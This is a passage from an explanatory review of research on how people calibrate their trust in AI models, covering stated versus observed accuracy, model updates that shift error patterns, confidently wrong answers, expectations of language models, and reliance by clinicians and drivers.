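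In another experiment, the model was right in 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases, and the second 20 predictions were the same for everyone. People followed the model less if they had seen it do badly. But even after seeing it get only 55% of cases right, people who had been told that its accuracy was 90% followed it more often than people who had been told it was 50%.

This looks like excessive trust. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would get 11 or fewer of 20 independent cases right only about six times in 100,000, so the stated figure almost certainly did not apply to these cases. Such a model would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time, so people who saw 80% accuracy had good reason to keep giving the 90% figure some weight.

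The evidence is mixed on whether a model's stated accuracy still affects how much people rely on it after they see how it performs. In a separate experiment, Yin and colleagues told people that a model was either 60% or 90% accurate, and found no significant difference in reliance between the two groups after they had seen 55% accuracy. They suggest that the gap between the stated figures was too small for the effect to show. Some people may also have kept following a poor model because they thought their own judgment was no better.

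### Updates that move the errors

Users learn from experience when to check a model's answer, since they can't tell this from its overall accuracy. An update to the model can make what they have learned wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with a game in which people decide whether objects are defective. For each object, a player can accept an AI's answer or use a slower method that is always right. Accepting a right answer earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and using the slower method earns nothing.

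In one experiment, players judged 150 objects with an AI that was initially 80% accurate and whose errors followed a pattern they could learn, such as failing on blue squares. Halfway through, some players received an update that raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. They earned more than they would have without the update if it introduced no new errors, but less if it moved the errors to other objects.

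The payments show how this can happen. Suppose the old AI gets 20 blue squares wrong in every 100 objects, and a player has learned to check the blue squares.

| AI | What the player does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, errs on 20 blue squares | Checks blue squares | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New, errs on 15 of the blue squares | Checks blue squares | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
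| New, errs on 15 red circles instead | Checks blue squares | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |
| Either new AI, once the player knows its errors | Checks only those 15 objects | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

When an update changes the pattern of the AI's errors, the player loses 3 cents per object until learning the new pattern and then gains 0.2 cents per object compared with the old AI. If relearning takes 25 objects, the player needs another 375 to recover the loss. The game ended 75 objects after the update, so it shows only that such an update can do harm in the short term. Players also learned the result of every decision immediately. Relearning could take far longer in a hospital where staff learn outcomes months later.

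The same payments are also relevant to Woods's point about unpredictability. If the old AI's 20 errors were random, a player who accepted every answer would earn 80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0 cents, the same as someone who never used the AI. If the errors followed a pattern, a player who learned it could avoid them and earn $3.20 from the same 80% accuracy. Bansal and colleagues report that players found it harder to learn when to trust the AI if its errors were partly random.

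Retraining is a common remedy for drift, and it can easily move a model's errors. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000. They measured compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. For a simple model of deaths in hospital, the larger training set raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 40%. Developers can raise it by changing the training loss to

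L + λD

where L is the usual loss and D is the same loss counted only on cases that the old model got right. With λ = 1, a new mistake costs twice as much as a mistake the old model also made. Some gain in compatibility usually cost little accuracy, but very high compatibility cost more.

Users see different cases, so an update can suit one user better than another. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore adapts the method to individual users. Results varied considerably, and some versions made the trade-off worse for particular users.

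### Confidently wrong answers

A model that reports its confidence gives users another way to decide when to check its answers. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the reported confidence is unreliable. People saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned the result. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

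In one experiment, an AI normally got 70% of its answers right, and its right answers usually had higher confidence than its wrong ones. After ten normal answers, some people saw five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, and then the AI returned to normal. These people bet an average of 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only normal answers.

The researchers then varied the number of confidently wrong answers. The table shows four of the six groups.

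| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, last 20 questions | Judgments right, up to question 40 | Judgments right, last 20 questions | Later gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

One confidently wrong answer did not lower bets significantly, but three did. After five such answers, people's judgments had almost recovered by the last 20 questions, but their bets had not.

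Some distrust was reasonable because normal answers never had confidence above 85%, so in this experiment a higher score always meant a wrong answer. But people won as much for a correct judgment as they lost for an incorrect one. Someone who is right 90% of the time would gain an average of 8 cents per question by betting the full 10 cents, but only 4.2 cents by betting 5.3. Everyone bet too cautiously, and the confidently wrong answers made people even more cautious.

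The loss of trust also spread from one type of question to the other. When only the mathematics questions or only the trivia questions had confidently wrong answers, bets fell by 0.9 cents on that type and by 0.5 cents on the other. Low confidence in right answers reduced trust less, although it lowered later gains almost as much. Dhuliawala and colleagues observe that a standard measure of calibration treats both faults alike.

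### What people expect of language models

Learning where errors occur is harder with general-purpose language models, because nobody can try every kind of question and people have to generalize from a few answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw whether it had answered another correctly, and could then revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such responses on questions from 79 tasks. Participants did not change their estimate for most random pairs of questions, but a program could partly predict from the questions' text when they would.

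This way of generalizing can make a more capable model less useful. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model answers only arithmetic questions correctly. Another also answers multivariable calculus questions correctly but fails on single-variable calculus, which people would expect to be easier. If a user recognises the first model's limits and asks it only arithmetic questions, 100% of its answers are correct. If the user concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics and asks it equal numbers of all three types of question, 67% of its answers are correct.

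Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them. They predicted these choices from a statistical model of survey responses and did not observe people using the language models, so the study suggests this could happen in practice but does not show that it does.

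In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that models did better on questions people considered easy, but still got some of these wrong while solving much harder ones. Newer models declined fewer questions but gave more answers that were plausible but wrong, and people who checked these answers often accepted them as correct. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) reported that people tended to overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations increased people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

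Leading models now make far fewer mistakes on these kinds of questions. The remaining mistakes are not necessarily easier to anticipate, and users who rarely see an error have less reason to check.

### Clinicians and drivers

Short paid tasks can show that a particular pattern of errors changes reliance, because researchers assign the pattern at random, but they are a poor guide to how large the change would be at work. Yin and colleagues found that a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no detectable difference to reliance, but they caution that life-and-death decisions might be different. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that their participants answered questions in one sitting, and that long gaps between uses might weaken the memory of a mistake. In medicine, different errors are also rarely equally harmful, since missing a tumour is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary check.

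Experts can rely too little or too much on algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals, who made little use of advice from any source. When given algorithmic advice, they were less accurate than untrained people who followed it more. In a 2023 mammography study, Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists ten correct suggestions, supposedly from an AI system, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, though the most experienced resisted it better.

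Whether clinicians trust a tool too little depends on how well it performs at their own hospital. At Michigan, about seven in eight patients flagged by the Epic Sepsis Model did not have sepsis, so staff who gave its alerts little weight were not necessarily averse to algorithms. To tell warranted distrust from excessive distrust, a hospital would need to compare staff decisions with outcomes, separately for correct and incorrect alerts.

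Drivers face rarer errors than the people in these experiments, most of whom saw several mistakes within minutes. Suppose a software update raises a driving system's failure rate from one trip in 1,000 to one in 200. If failures are independent, a driver has a 78% chance of seeing no failures in the next 50 trips. Most drivers would therefore have no personal reason to change their behaviour, even though the system had become five times as likely to fail. The experiments on lost trust provide little evidence about these drivers, who have not yet seen the system fail.
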